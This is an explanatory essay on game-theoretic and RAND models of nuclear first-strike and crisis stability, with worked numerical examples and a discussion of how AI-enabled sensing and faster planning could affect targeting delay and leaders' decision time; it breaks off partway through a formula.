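# Formal models of nuclear crisis stability and the effect of AI on targeting and decision time

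## Crisis stability and what AI might change

Crisis stability exists when neither of two nuclear-armed states has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. American strategists took up the idea in the late 1950s and later built mathematical models of it, which typically compare the losses from attacking now with the losses from waiting. The results depend on a few physical quantities: how close warheads land to their targets, how many hidden missiles an attacker can find, and how much time each side has. Artificial intelligence could shift those quantities, for the attacker or for the defender, and may also change how leaders interpret a warning.

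### First strikes, second strikes and the reason to wait

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. In the RAND study *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) counts only large-scale attacks on the opponent's homeland as first strikes, which excludes a single demonstration shot during a war in Europe. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive.

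A *counterforce* attack targets the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. Such an attack can use conventional weapons. *World nuclear forces*, the yearly survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that in May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

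Suppose country A has 100 missiles and country B could destroy 95 of them in a surprise attack. On an ordinary day, B has no wish to attack. But in a crisis, with war looking likely, B's leaders must chobetween being hit by 100 missiles and being hit by five. A's leaders know this, so they have a reason to fire before B destroys their missiles. Both sides then have a reason to strike first, even though neither wants a war. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in a 1958 paper. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) traces the idea of stability to that paper.

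If A's missiles were instead placed where B could destroy only ten, A could retaliate with the other ninety. B would gain almost nothing by striking first, and A would have no need to hurry. A state in A's position "can afford to hold back", in the words of a Cold War strategist quoted by the Hudson Institute. B knows this and can relax a little too, so B is, surprisingly, safer when A's weapons are hard to destroy.

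First-strike stability is the condition in which the forces of both sides give neither a reason to strike first in a crisis. Deterrence requires only that the prospect of retaliation make attack a bad choice. Two states can therefore deter each other in normal times while owning forces that would reward whoever struck first once war seemed close. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a RAND publication, calls first-strike stability a more demanding criterion than deterrence for judging a nuclear force.

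The two aims can even conflict. The United States has promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and Davis notes that this promise loses some credibility if an American first strike becomes unthinkable, though he believes strategists have substantially exaggerated the problem. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, takes it more seriously. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan any nuclear use as "a war of nerve", meant to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk. At about the same time, he was co-writing a book on how to reduce that risk.

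Crisis stability is wider than first-strike stability. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, calls first-strike stability necessary but not sufficient for it. The hardness of a silo or the accuracy of a missile goes easily into an equation; bad advice, misperception and panic do not, and Cold War modellers mostly left them out. The PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) draws the line in much the same place, treating first-strike stability as the mainly technical part of crisis stability. (Writers also speak of "strategic stability", which can mean anything from a lack of first-strike incentives to a lack of war between nuclear powers, as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out.)

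Acton also criticizes the models for concentrating on the less likely danger, an all-out attempt to disarm the other side. He thinks a state that fears a nuclear attack is much more likely to fire one or two weapons to frighten its opponent into backing down. In 2013, he judged that only Russia came close to having the ability to attempt a disarming strike against the United States.

Davis and his colleagues wrote short stories that ended in a plausible decision to strike first, checked them against research on how people make mistakes, and categorized the leaders' reasoning. Most of the paths to a first strike involved desperation and fatalism rather than calculation. Leaders came to believe that total war was inevitable, that the enemy was almost certain to go first, or that going second would be far worse than going first. Calculations of a nuclear exchange can test only the last of these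 beliefs. Davis admits that stories are weak evidence about what real leaders would do, but they show how a leader could decide to strike first even when the forces look stable in such calculations.

He also wrote down what one would ideally want to know, the probability $S(T)$ that no first strike happens during a period $T$:

$$S(T) \approx 1 - \int P(x;T)\,F(x)\,dx$$

Here $x$ is a state of the world, $P$ measures how likely that state is to arise during the period, and $F$ is the chance that somebody in it strikes first. Nobody can fill in these numbers, but the formula is still useful because it separates reducing the number of crises from making a first strike less likely in each one. It also shows how small risks add up. If every serious crisis carried a 1 per cent chance of a first strike, the chance of at least one first strike in twenty crises would be about 18 per cent.

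### Silos, mobile launchers and submarines

Kent and his colleagues found that cutting the American and Soviet arsenals alone would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than the number of weapons. Models of first-strike stability distinguish three ways of basing long-range missiles.

A silo is a reinforced underground tube. Its location is known, so the missile's survival depends on the silo's strength and the attacker's accuracy. Silos are a particular concern when the attacker's missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a different target. One such missile can threaten up to ten silos, as Kristensen and Korda point out, and this puts pressure on the silos' owner to fire early in a crisis.

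A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It is much easier to damage than a silo, but survives because the attacker does not know where it is. A missile submarine (SSBN) is nuclear-powered, carries nuclear ballistic missiles, and hides in the ocean.

Acton observes that mobile weapons, which survive by hiding, have generally been less accurate than fixed ones and have carried less. He presumes that states built them largely because they can survive an attack. Every nuclear-armed state has road-mobile missiles, missile submarines or both. To hide, launchers must first leave their garrisons and submarines must leave port, which can take hours or days and may look to a nervous opponent like preparation for an attack. Bombers can survive only if they take off in time.

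The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The division of Russia's missiles between silos and vehicles comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The table covers the five states with the largest stockpiles and leaves out bombers and short-range weapons.

| State | Missiles in silos | Mobile launchers | Missile submarines | Warheads in military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
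| United States | 400 | none | 14 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 126 | 198 | 13 | 4,400 |
| China | 343 | 132, plus about 100 of intermediate range | 6 | 620 |
| France | none | none | 4 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | none | none | 4 | 225 |

The United States keeps most of its deployed strategic warheads on submarines, about 970 of roughly 1,670, compared with 400 in silos. Russia has more long-range missiles on vehicles than in silos. *Current status*, a separate tally by the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, matches the Bulletin's counts of 198 mobile launchers and 13 submarines but lists only 112 missiles in silos. It leaves out 40 old heavy missiles that the Bulletin still includes, and counts 26 more of the newer Topol-M and Yars missiles in silos. One might expect the counts to differ on the mobile forces rather than on the fixed silos.

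China's figures require the most careful interpretation. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, which have many more silos than that. Kristensen and Korda think perhaps 34 of China's 620 warheads are with operational forces and nearly all the rest are in storage. An attacker might therefore target the storage sites as well as the missiles.

Britain keeps at least one submarine at sea at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard. France also depends mainly on submarines, and has about 50 nuclear-capable aircraft. Of the four smaller arsenals, India has 88 land-based launchers and three submarines that may be operational, and Pakistan has 126 land-based launchers and no nuclear missile in service at sea. North Korea has only land-based missiles. Israel probably has about 50 land-based missiles, as well as aircraft and five diesel-electric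 submarines that may carry nuclear cruise missiles. All these numbers have become less certain since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired without a replacement.

### Accuracy, finding and time

A rough formula relates how a force is based to how much of it survives an attack. Suppose a state has $N$ launchers, and an attacker finds a share $f$ of them and fires one warhead at each. Let $k$ be the kill probability, the chance that a warhead destroys its target. On average, $N(1 - fk)$ launchers survive.

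For silos $f$ is 1, so the result depends on $k$, which depends heavily on accuracy. Accuracy is usually measured by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the warheads aimed at a point land. For hidden forces the share found usually matters more. Russia's 198 mobile launchers can carry 558 warheads, by the Bulletin's estimate. If $k$ is 0.9, an attacker who finds half of the launchers leaves about 109. One who finds nine in ten still leaves about 38, with about 106 warheads, and still faces all of Russia's submarines. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why arguments about finding mobile missiles are so often about the last few. Britain, by contrast, normally has only one submarine on patrol, so an attacker finds either the whole patrolling force or none of it.

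Two time intervals affect crisis stability. The attacker's targeting delay runs from seeing a target to a weapon arriving there. During that delay, the area in which a moving target may be, called its uncertainty area, keeps growing, so an attacker may no longer be able to hit a launcher it found an hour ago. The defender's decision time runs from the first warning of an attack to the last moment at which an order can still take effect. It is shortest for a state that plans to launch on warning, firing its missiles before the attack lands.

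AI could affect these quantities by several routes:

- Image and signal analysis. Software that picks launchers out of satellite pictures, or a submarine's sound out of ocean noise, would raise the share found, above all where states collect more data than their analysts can look at.
- Fusion of many sensors. Radar, photographs, intercepted radio and underwater microphones each give partial and doubtful detections. Combining them could turn several weak clues into one good one, and could keep hold of a target when a single sensor loses it.
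- Faster planning. Matching weapons to targets more quickly would shorten the targeting delay, and replanning after a missile fails could raise the chance of destroying a silo. The effect on accuracy itself is less obvious, since much of that comes from guidance hardware. The American B61-12 nuclear bomb, for instance, hits closer to its target than the older versions did because it has a guided tail kit.
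- Faster assessment of warning. A system that sorts real attacks from false alarms sooner would give leaders back some minutes. It could also leave them with a confident wrong answer and less time to doubt it.
- Better deception by the defender. The same software can help a state see its launchers as the enemy's software sees them, time their movements to gaps in satellite coverage, and place decoys that cost the attacker a warhead each.

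Outsiders cannot easily tell how far any of this has gone. Kristensen and Korda report that machine learning now contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that it is usually assumed to be used mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring rather than targeting and launch decisions. That assumption is about secret systems, and because it covers nuclear command, it has little bearing on how intelligence agencies use machine learning to search for other countries' missiles.

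The literature disagrees about whether the larger danger is that nuclear weapons are becoming easier to find or that leaders will act out of haste and fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean" and of AI that could pinpoint every mobile launcher. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball worries that leaders will have less time for judgement and will trust a machine's analysis too much. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) traces the concern about compressed decisions to earlier work by the scholar James Johnson. The two dangers can reinforce each other because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, states that think their weapons have become easier to find will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously.

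## Schelling's model of mutual fear and the game theory that followed

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two opponents who both prefer peace could reason their way into war. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, reissued as Schelling (1980), opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the householder may think the burglar is about to shoot, the burglar may think that the householder thinks so, and either may fire in what he considers self-defence. Schelling wanted to know whether rational calculation would make a small temptation to shoot grow with each round of this reasoning until somebody fired.

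### A threshold for striking first

Take one side's decision on its own. Let $F$ be the cost to a state of striking first, which is mainly the retaliation that follows, and let $S$ be the cost of being struck first. Peace costs nothing. The state's leaders believe there is a chance $p$ that the enemy is about to attack. If they wait, they lose $S$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, so waiting costs $pS$ on average. Striking costs $F$ whatever the enemy was planning. Striking is therefore cheaper when

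$$pS > F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{S}.$$

If $F/S$ is 0.9, striking makes sense only when leaders are more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming, whereas at 0.3 they need to be just over 30 per cent sure. It is hard to imagine evidence that would make a leader 90 per cent sure of an attack that has not begun, but a bad crisis could plausibly make one 30 per cent sure. RAND's stability index uses the same ratio.

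Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk" and thought American policy should try to raise it for both sides. When it is low, he argued, a state might find it rational to attack on the ambiguous evidence that any warning system occasionally produces.

Better counterforce lowers $F$, because fewer enemy weapons survive to retaliate. Suppose all 100 of country A's missiles would hit country B if A struck first. If B strikes first and destroys ten of them, 90 remain to hit B in retaliation. If it destroys 70, only 30 remain. If damage is proportional to the number of missiles that land, B's threshold is 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

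Damage probably does not rise in proportion to the number of missiles, since the first few can hit the largest cities. McRae, Lowry and Samson, in *Stability a Criterion for Evaluating Inspection and Control Systems*, a secret American study of October 1958, judged that fewer than 100 delivered missiles could destroy the United States beyond hope of recovery. The last column of the table uses a purely illustrative rate, with every ten missiles destroying half of what is still standing.

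| A's missiles destroyed by B's first strike | Missiles that hit B | $F/S$ if damage is proportional | $F/S$ if every ten missiles halve what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.90 | almost 1 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Under the second assumption, B's threshold falls to about 0.3 only if B can destroy 95 missiles. The threshold stays high until B can destroy nearly all the missiles, then drops sharply.

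Counterforce also changes the other side's threshold for attacking. Ellsberg considered a plan to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. They would add little to deterrence because a Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, but they would do great harm if the United States used them first. The plan would therefore leave the United States better off if it struck first and the Soviet Union worse off if it was struck, so both countries would need less certainty before attacking. He preferred submarines, hardened silos and mobile missiles, which make a force harder to destroy without adding much to its power to disarm the enemy.

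The assumption that peace costs nothing matters as well. Leaders who are losing a conventional war, or who face an uprising at home, may expect to suffer even if no nuclear attack comes. Call that cost $P$. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{F-P}{S-P}.$$

With $S$ at 100 and $P$ at 20, a threshold of 0.9 falls only to about 0.88, but a threshold of 0.3 falls to about 0.13. If $P$ rises above $F$, leaders who follow this calculation attack even if they have no fear of the enemy. A losing war is therefore most dangerous when leaders already expect to suffer fairly little from striking first.

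### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling's first model is a game between two states that each face this choice. Each has some chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, error or accident, and both sides know both numbers. On his scale peace is worth 1 to each side, simultaneous attack is worth 0, a successful surprise attack is worth $h$, and suffering one is worth $-h$. A side does better to wait as long as the other's chance of irrational attack stays below $1-h$. (This is a version of the $F/S$ rule in which attacking at the same moment as the enemy is worse than catching it by surprise.)

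Schelling set $h$ at 0.5, which puts the limit at 50 per cent. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to wait. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other should attack in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, should attack too.

Schelling could not get his model to produce a spiral in which each side's fear keeps increasing the other's. Two basic risks of 20 per cent stay at 20 per cent however long the players think about each other. Both sides attack if the basic risk is large enough to justify it; otherwise, neither side's fear adds to the other's risk of being attacked. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the players move in turn several times.

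In his second model, Schelling found his spiral by having each side set the sensitivity of a warning system instead of deciding whether to attack. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss a real attack, but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and trigger retaliation for an attack that never happened. When A becomes more likely to attack by mistake, B usually responds by making its own system more sensitive, which makes B more dangerous to A.

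Suppose A's chance of a mistaken attack rises by $a$ percentage points for every point that B's rises, and B's rises by $b$ points for every point that A's rises. The loop dies out when

$$ab < 1.$$

Suppose an incident adds one point to A's chance. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, B adds half a point, A adds a quarter, B adds an eighth, and so on, until A ends about 1.3 points above where it started. If both are 0.9, A ends about 5.3 points higher. If both are 1.2, each round of reactions is larger than the last, and the process continues until there is a war or one state stops reacting. Whether the reactions die out depends only on the product of $a$ and $b$, so a calm state can offset a nervous one. If one state overreacts at 1.5 and the other responds at 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the reactions die out.

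Even if the feedback loop stabilizes, both sides end up worse off than necessary, because each has made its warning system more sensitive than it would if the two could agree on a lower sensitivity. Schelling showed that if two states were equally unlikely to launch a deliberate attack and had to have identical warning systems, they would prefer to have none. But such a bargain is difficult to enforce, because the rules for interpreting an alarm exist mostly on paper and in people's heads, where the other side cannot inspect them.

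Wilson traces the second model to Schelling's training as a Keynesian economist in the 1940s. The condition for a stable balance of fear has the same form as the condition for a stable national income. Wilson also points out that Schelling gave up the far-sighted players of the first model to get this result. In the second model, each side assumes that the other's settings will stay where they are, turns out to be wrong, adjusts, and makes the same assumption again. Frightened people might behave this way, and so might two automated alert systems that track each other's posture.

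### Small doubts

The first model is stable partly because both sides know both probabilities. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) removes this shared knowledge in a model of two armed groups that choose between peace and a surprise attack in each period. Each group has its own very accurate estimate of how much peace is worth, but the estimates differ slightly, and neither group sees the other's.

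A group with a bad enough estimate attacks regardless of what it expects the other to do. A group with a slightly better estimate knows that the other may have received the bad one, so it attacks as a precaution. A group with an even better estimate has to worry that the other will attack as a precaution, and the same reasoning applies to successively better estimates. It stops only where a group would rather wait even if it thought the other had a 50% chance of attacking.

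Put in terms of costs, with $W$ for the cost to each side when both attack at once, peace survives small doubts if

$$F + W > S.$$

If a side loses no more in a simultaneous attack than by striking first, $W$ equals $F$, and the condition is that $F/S$ exceeds one half. A ratio of 0.9 meets this condition easily, but a ratio of 0.3 fails it, even when the differences between the two estimates shrink to almost nothing. If neither side had any doubts, peace could hold at 0.3, because neither gains by attacking an opponent it knows to be peaceful. The cut-off depends on $W$, and falls to one third if $W$ is halfway between $F$ and $S$.

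Chassang and Padro i Miquel note that it makes little difference whether the doubt concerns the value of peace or the gains from attacking. The doubt could therefore be about how many of a state's launchers its rival can find. AI progress would tend to create such doubt, since neither state could be sure how well the other's software works.

In their model, more weapons on both sides always make peace easier to keep under full information, because war becomes more painful. With small doubts, more weapons can make peace harder to keep if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. The danger is greatest with weapons of intermediate power. Very destructive weapons, such as nuclear bombs, keep the peace because both sides are ruined whoever attacks first. This last result assumes that a first strike cannot disarm the victim, an assumption that better counterforce would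 weaken.

Unequal forces can also make a crisis more stable, since a much stronger side has little to fear from an attack and a much weaker side has little to gain by attacking first. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter an attack. A lopsided nuclear balance is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than an even one, as long as the weaker state's threat to retaliate is believable.

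*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) narrows the conditions further. In its model, one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive only if the cost of conflict is small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise the game resembles Chicken, in which each side backs off if it expects the other to be aggressive. Because the cost of nuclear war is extremely high, Schelling's loop of mutual fear should not normally apply. It could apply if a state came to believe that a first strike would prevent most of the retaliation.

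### The option of giving way

The $F/S$ threshold leaves leaders with two choices, but in a real crisis they can usually concede as well. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) describes a crisis between two states that can both retaliate after any attack. Deliberately starting a nuclear war would be suicidal, so neither state can credibly threaten to do it, but each can let the crisis continue and accept a growing risk of losing control of events. The idea comes from Schelling, who compared it to rocking a boat with both people in it.

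Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it will accept to prevail. If both states know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one gives way at the outset and there is no crisis. A crisis occurs when each has reason to think it may be the more resolute. It ends when one side finds the risk too high and gives way, or when a war that neither wanted begins.

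A state that can limit the damage from a nuclear strike should be willing to run a greater risk of one. As a rough example, if a state would lose 10 units by giving way and 100 in a nuclear strike, it should be willing to run a risk of up to 10 per cent. If it can halve the damage from a strike, it should be willing to run a risk of up to 20 per cent. Powell similarly concludes that American missile defences, unless extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, because the country would press its interests harder. This could happen even if no one overestimated the defences. Counterforce, the ability to destroy enemy missiles before launch, ought to have a similar effect.

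*Conflicts that leave something to chance* extends the idea to conventional war. Two states dispute something that matters to both, but not enough for either to deliberately launch a nuclear first strike. They may still fight over it with conventional forces, at some risk of nuclear war. The size and placement of those forces affect both who is likely to win and how great that risk is.

Suppose leaders can either concede, at a loss of 10, or strike first, at a loss $F$ of 30, and that being struck first means a loss $S$ of 100. If conceding reliably ends the danger, it brings a smaller loss than striking however likely an attack seemed beforehand, and the advantage of going first never leads to war. Striking can be the better choice only if leaders think the enemy might attack even after they concede. The expected loss from conceding is then 10 plus 100 times the chance of such an attack,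 which exceeds 30 once that chance passes 20 per cent. If $F$ were 90, the chance would have to pass 80 per cent. A large first-strike advantage is therefore much less dangerous when leaders believe that conceding will end the crisis, but nearly as dangerous as Schelling feared when they believe the enemy will attack anyway.

Results like these depend on how the modeller sets up the game. *Crisis stability games* (1993) extends a model of escalation in two ways and finds that the solution can switch from restraint to preemption depending on the game's structure and the values assigned to the outcomes. Stability in a single model is therefore weak evidence that a real crisis would be stable.

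In *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, Wagner (1991) uses models in which states are unsure about each other to explain why the superpowers spent so much on counterforce, even if giving way is usually better than striking. In his account, a state builds counterforce to persuade the enemy that it might strike first as a last resort, and it can do this without being confident of winning. Wagner concludes that building such forces is not necessarily irrational.

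The argument matters most for the American promise to defend allies. Lowering $F$ from 90 to 30 makes that promise easier to believe and may discourage an enemy from starting a war. But if war starts anyway, American leaders need much less evidence of an incoming attack before striking looks sensible, and the enemy's leaders know this.

### Hidden advantages

The models described so far assume that both sides know roughly what the consequences of a first strike would be. That assumption can fail when a state finds a new way to track its rival's launchers, because it has good reason to keep the discovery secret.

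Schelling noticed that a state can gain from being unable to surprise its enemy. In one of his examples, one side has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and the other has a 20 per cent chance. The side less likely to attack irrationally should strike first. Its opponent knows this and strikes too, so both end up with 0, the value of simultaneous war on a scale where peace is worth 1. If the first side could not achieve surprise, it would prefer to wait, and waiting would be worth 0.08 to it.

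But the opponent has to be able to see the change. Schelling suggested that a state might visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He concluded that there are "military capabilities we might prefer not to have".

Better search software is hard to renounce in this way. It may work on satellite pictures that a state already collects, so other states would have no new hardware to observe. Its advantage is also easy to lose, because an opponent who learns of the software can move launchers more often or hide them differently.

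Suppose such software cuts B's loss from striking first from 90 to 30, with $S$ at 100, and A does not know. A thinks B would need to be 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking, but 30 per cent is now enough. A therefore feels safe and takes no extra precautions. If B reveals the software to frighten A into concessions, A changes how it hides its launchers and B's loss rises back towards 90. B can therefore use the advantage in a war but hardly at all in a negotiation. B may also worry that A will discover the software, which is a reason to act early.

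A could make the opposite mistake and suspect B of having software that B lacks. A would then expect B to strike on slight evidence, and might feel obliged to strike first. B would have trouble reassuring A, because it is hard to prove that one's analysts cannot find something.

Schelling hoped that openness would help, and thought each side should want the other to see for itself that it was not preparing a surprise attack. McRae and colleagues were less sure. They warned that inspections could reveal weaknesses and improve each side's information about targets so much that too few weapons would survive a surprise attack. It is therefore safer to reassure an opponent by letting it confirm that bombers are on the ground than to let it learn where mobile missiles are hidden.

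### Leaders who do not calculate

Davis, whose stories explained first strikes mostly by desperation and fatalism, objects to the whole approach. He argues that analysts usually give too much weight to the vulnerability of weapons and too little to how leaders think. Research on human reasoning partly supports him. People ignore small probabilities, overstate the merits of the option they already favour, attribute pure malevolence to opponents and resist information that contradicts their beliefs.

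He also expects leaders in a crisis to be erratic about which outcomes they consider. They may reject one option because of its worst case and then, when desperate, choose another because of its best case. Suppose a first strike would probably lead to a loss of 90, but might lead to a loss of only 40 in the best case. With $S$ at 100, an analyst in peacetime calculates a threshold of 0.9, while a desperate leader who considers only the best case uses 0.4.

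Much of this fits into the same equation. Desperation about the existing situation raises $P$, wishful thinking lowers $F$, and fatalism raises $p$. The algebra supports Davis on fatalism, because a leader who is 95 per cent sure that the enemy is about to attack will strike whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.9. Protecting silos and hiding launchers will not stop a leader that certain unless striking first is almost as bad as being struck. Davis wanted military planners to keep repeating that even a first strike could not save the country, which amounts to telling leaders that $F/S$ is close to 1.

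The equation does not explain where $p$ comes from. Schelling's warning model goes a little further by making each side's danger depend on the other's, but he gives no estimates of how strongly real states react. Davis proposed computer models that represent, step by step, how very different kinds of leader might reason. Officials could use them in war games to recognize dangerous ideas before a crisis, and staff could prepare information to counter those ideas when they came up.

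Davis was not wholly pessimistic. He thought that political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, that many of them seek a range of advice, and that staff procedures can slow a rash decision. He worried more about military commanders with delegated authority, who might have poorer information and see their job as completing a mission. He conceded that nobody can validate such models empirically. The same is true of the $F/S$ threshold, since no nuclear-armed state has launched a first strike on another.

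## The RAND first-strike stability index, with a worked example

Using the threshold $F/S$ requires numbers for the cost of striking first and the cost of being struck first. In the late 1980s, a small RAND team led by Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, worked out how to calculate both from a list of each side's weapons. Kent later described the work in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008).

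Analysts usually judged deterrence by asking whether the Soviet Union would lose more by attacking than by waiting, and they assumed that waiting carried no loss. Kent wanted a measure that also counted what each side could lose by waiting. He limited it to first-strike stability because he thought nobody could quantify the wider pressures of a crisis.

### From weapons to a single number

The calculation starts with an exchange model of a first strike. The attacker fires first at the targets where each warhead used destroys the most enemy warheads. Kent's order is submarines in port, bombers on the ground, missiles in silos, and finally the stretches of ocean where submarines patrol and the airspace into which bombers escape. An attacker may skip the ocean and airspace because attacking them uses up many warheads for little gain. The model gives the number of warheads the victim can still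 retaliate with and the number the attacker has left for other targets.

Those other targets, which RAND called "value", included the population, war industry, forces for fighting abroad and the national leadership. The second step converts warheads into the share of value they would destroy, using a curve that flattens as the best targets run out. RAND estimated that 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 per cent of American value but only about 55 per cent of Soviet value, which was less concentrated.

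The third step converts damage into a cost for each side:

$$C = D_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,(1 - D_{\text{enemy}})$$

$D$ is the share of value destroyed. Each side's cost is the share of its own value destroyed plus $\lambda$ times the share of the enemy's value it fails to destroy. Kent set $\lambda$ at 0.3. If each side loses 70 per cent of its value, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

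Finally, the model calculates this cost for each side twice, once for striking first ($C_1$) and once for being struck first ($C_2$). The index multiplies the two ratios:

$$\frac{C_1^{\text{US}}}{C_2^{\text{US}}} \times \frac{C_1^{\text{Sov}}}{C_2^{\text{Sov}}}$$

As an example, suppose whichever side strikes first has 2,000 warheads left for value targets. Suppose also that American retaliation would destroy 30 per cent of Soviet value and Soviet retaliation 50 per cent of American value. (The last two figures are invented.)

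| | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.36 | 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.51 |
| United States | 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.635 | 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 1.01 | 0.63 |

The product is 0.32. The index is 1 when neither side can limit the damage to itself by striking first, and 0 when either side could strike first at no cost. Kent's team normally used it to compare one pair of forces with another, and did not treat any particular value as safe or dangerous.

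Multiplying the ratios hides which side is under more pressure to strike first. An index of 0.32 could mean that both sides have a ratio of about 0.57, or that one has a ratio of 1 and the other 0.32. In the second case, striking looks better than waiting to the leaders of the side with the lower ratio once they are more than 32 per cent sure of an incoming attack.

### Why fewer weapons may not help

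Kent's team found that American and Soviet forces were fairly stable by this measure, even at their everyday level of alert. Enough of each side's weapons would survive a first strike to do the attacker severe damage, whatever the attacker did.

The index also helps explain their finding that basing matters more than numbers. If a state has a large retaliatory force that its enemy cannot target, additional enemy warheads matter little. Cutting the wrong weapons can even reduce stability. Kent gives the example of a treaty that reduces the number of missile submarines without raising the share kept at sea. If half the submarines are at sea, cutting a fleet from 30 to 20 reduces the number that an attacker cannot easily reach from 15 to ten. A ban on mobile land-based missiles would have a similar effect. Kent and colleagues therefore recommended that any reductions come with better basing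 for the remaining missiles.

By the same logic, some kinds of cheating on an arms treaty would improve the index, a result the team decided not to emphasize. If each side knew that the other had extra, illegal missiles but did not know where they were, neither could destroy them in a first strike.

Putting nuclear forces on alert increases stability in the index, because dispersed forces are harder to destroy. This finding was also unpopular, since many people believe that alerts bring war closer. Kent wanted leaders on both sides to regard an early alert as stabilizing. But the index leaves out how the opponent interprets the alert, so it cannot show that alerts are safe on balance. Kent preferred forces that are hard to destroy even when they are not on alert, because their survival does not depend on anyone making the right decision in a crisis.

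Some American officials did not want the Soviet Union to have such forces. Kent recalls that around 1985 a government working group criticized one of his arms control proposals for allowing, and even encouraging, the Soviets to make their weapons less vulnerable. The group removed the criticism after he protested.

### Missile defence and additional powers

In 1983, President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and its supporters argued it would improve stability. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, examined what might happen during the transition to such a defence. They described a defence only by the number of warheads it could shoot down.

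In one of their examples, each side can stop 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union fires 5,000 accurate warheads at 1,000 American silos, and 1,200 get through, leaving only about 800 of the 2,000 warheads in the silos. The United States can retaliate with those and 3,000 on submarines, but the Soviet defence stops all 3,800. If the Soviet Union waits and the United States fires all 5,000 of its warheads first, up to 1,200 get through. The Soviet Union therefore escapes missile damage only by starting the war. The United States gets no such benefit from going first, because it has only 1,500 warheads suited to destroying silos and the Soviet defence would stop them all.

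Kent later calculated the index for many combinations of defences. It was fairly high when neither side had any, and high again when both had so much that neither could do much damage. In between, it fell into what he called a "sinkhole", where a defence could not stop a full attack but could stop the weakened retaliation after a first strike. When he showed a chart of these results to a senior official of the missile defence programme, the official said, "This is where we want to be", and pointed to roughly the lowest part.

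Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, thought there might be a limited level of defence that could stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without undermining stability between the superpowers. The first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level.

O'Neill (1987), in *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different index, derived from axioms. He found that defences tend to harm stability unless they are very large and the side that strikes first has no advantage in attacking the other's defences. His agreement with RAND is some evidence that the result does not come merely from how Kent defined cost.

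The effect of defences on first-strike stability depends on how many nuclear powers the model includes. In *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, Best and Bracken (1995) measured the incentives of all the major nuclear states, in every possible coalition, to attack first. Small and medium defences in the United States and Russia usually reduced stability when those were the only two powers, but increased it when the model included the others. This is probably because a modest defence can stop much of an attack from a small arsenal but has little effect on an attack from a large one.

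That improvement is a total over all coalitions. The American and Russian incentives to strike first increased, but the smaller powers' incentives fell by more. Someone who thinks a war between the two countries with the largest arsenals would be far worse than any other might reasonably reject that tradeoff.

### Canavan's version and the uncertain first move

Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote the costs as explicit formulas. In Canavan (2001), *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, the cost of striking first is

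$$C_1 = \frac{1 - e^{-kS'} + L\,e^{-k'F}}{1+L}.$$

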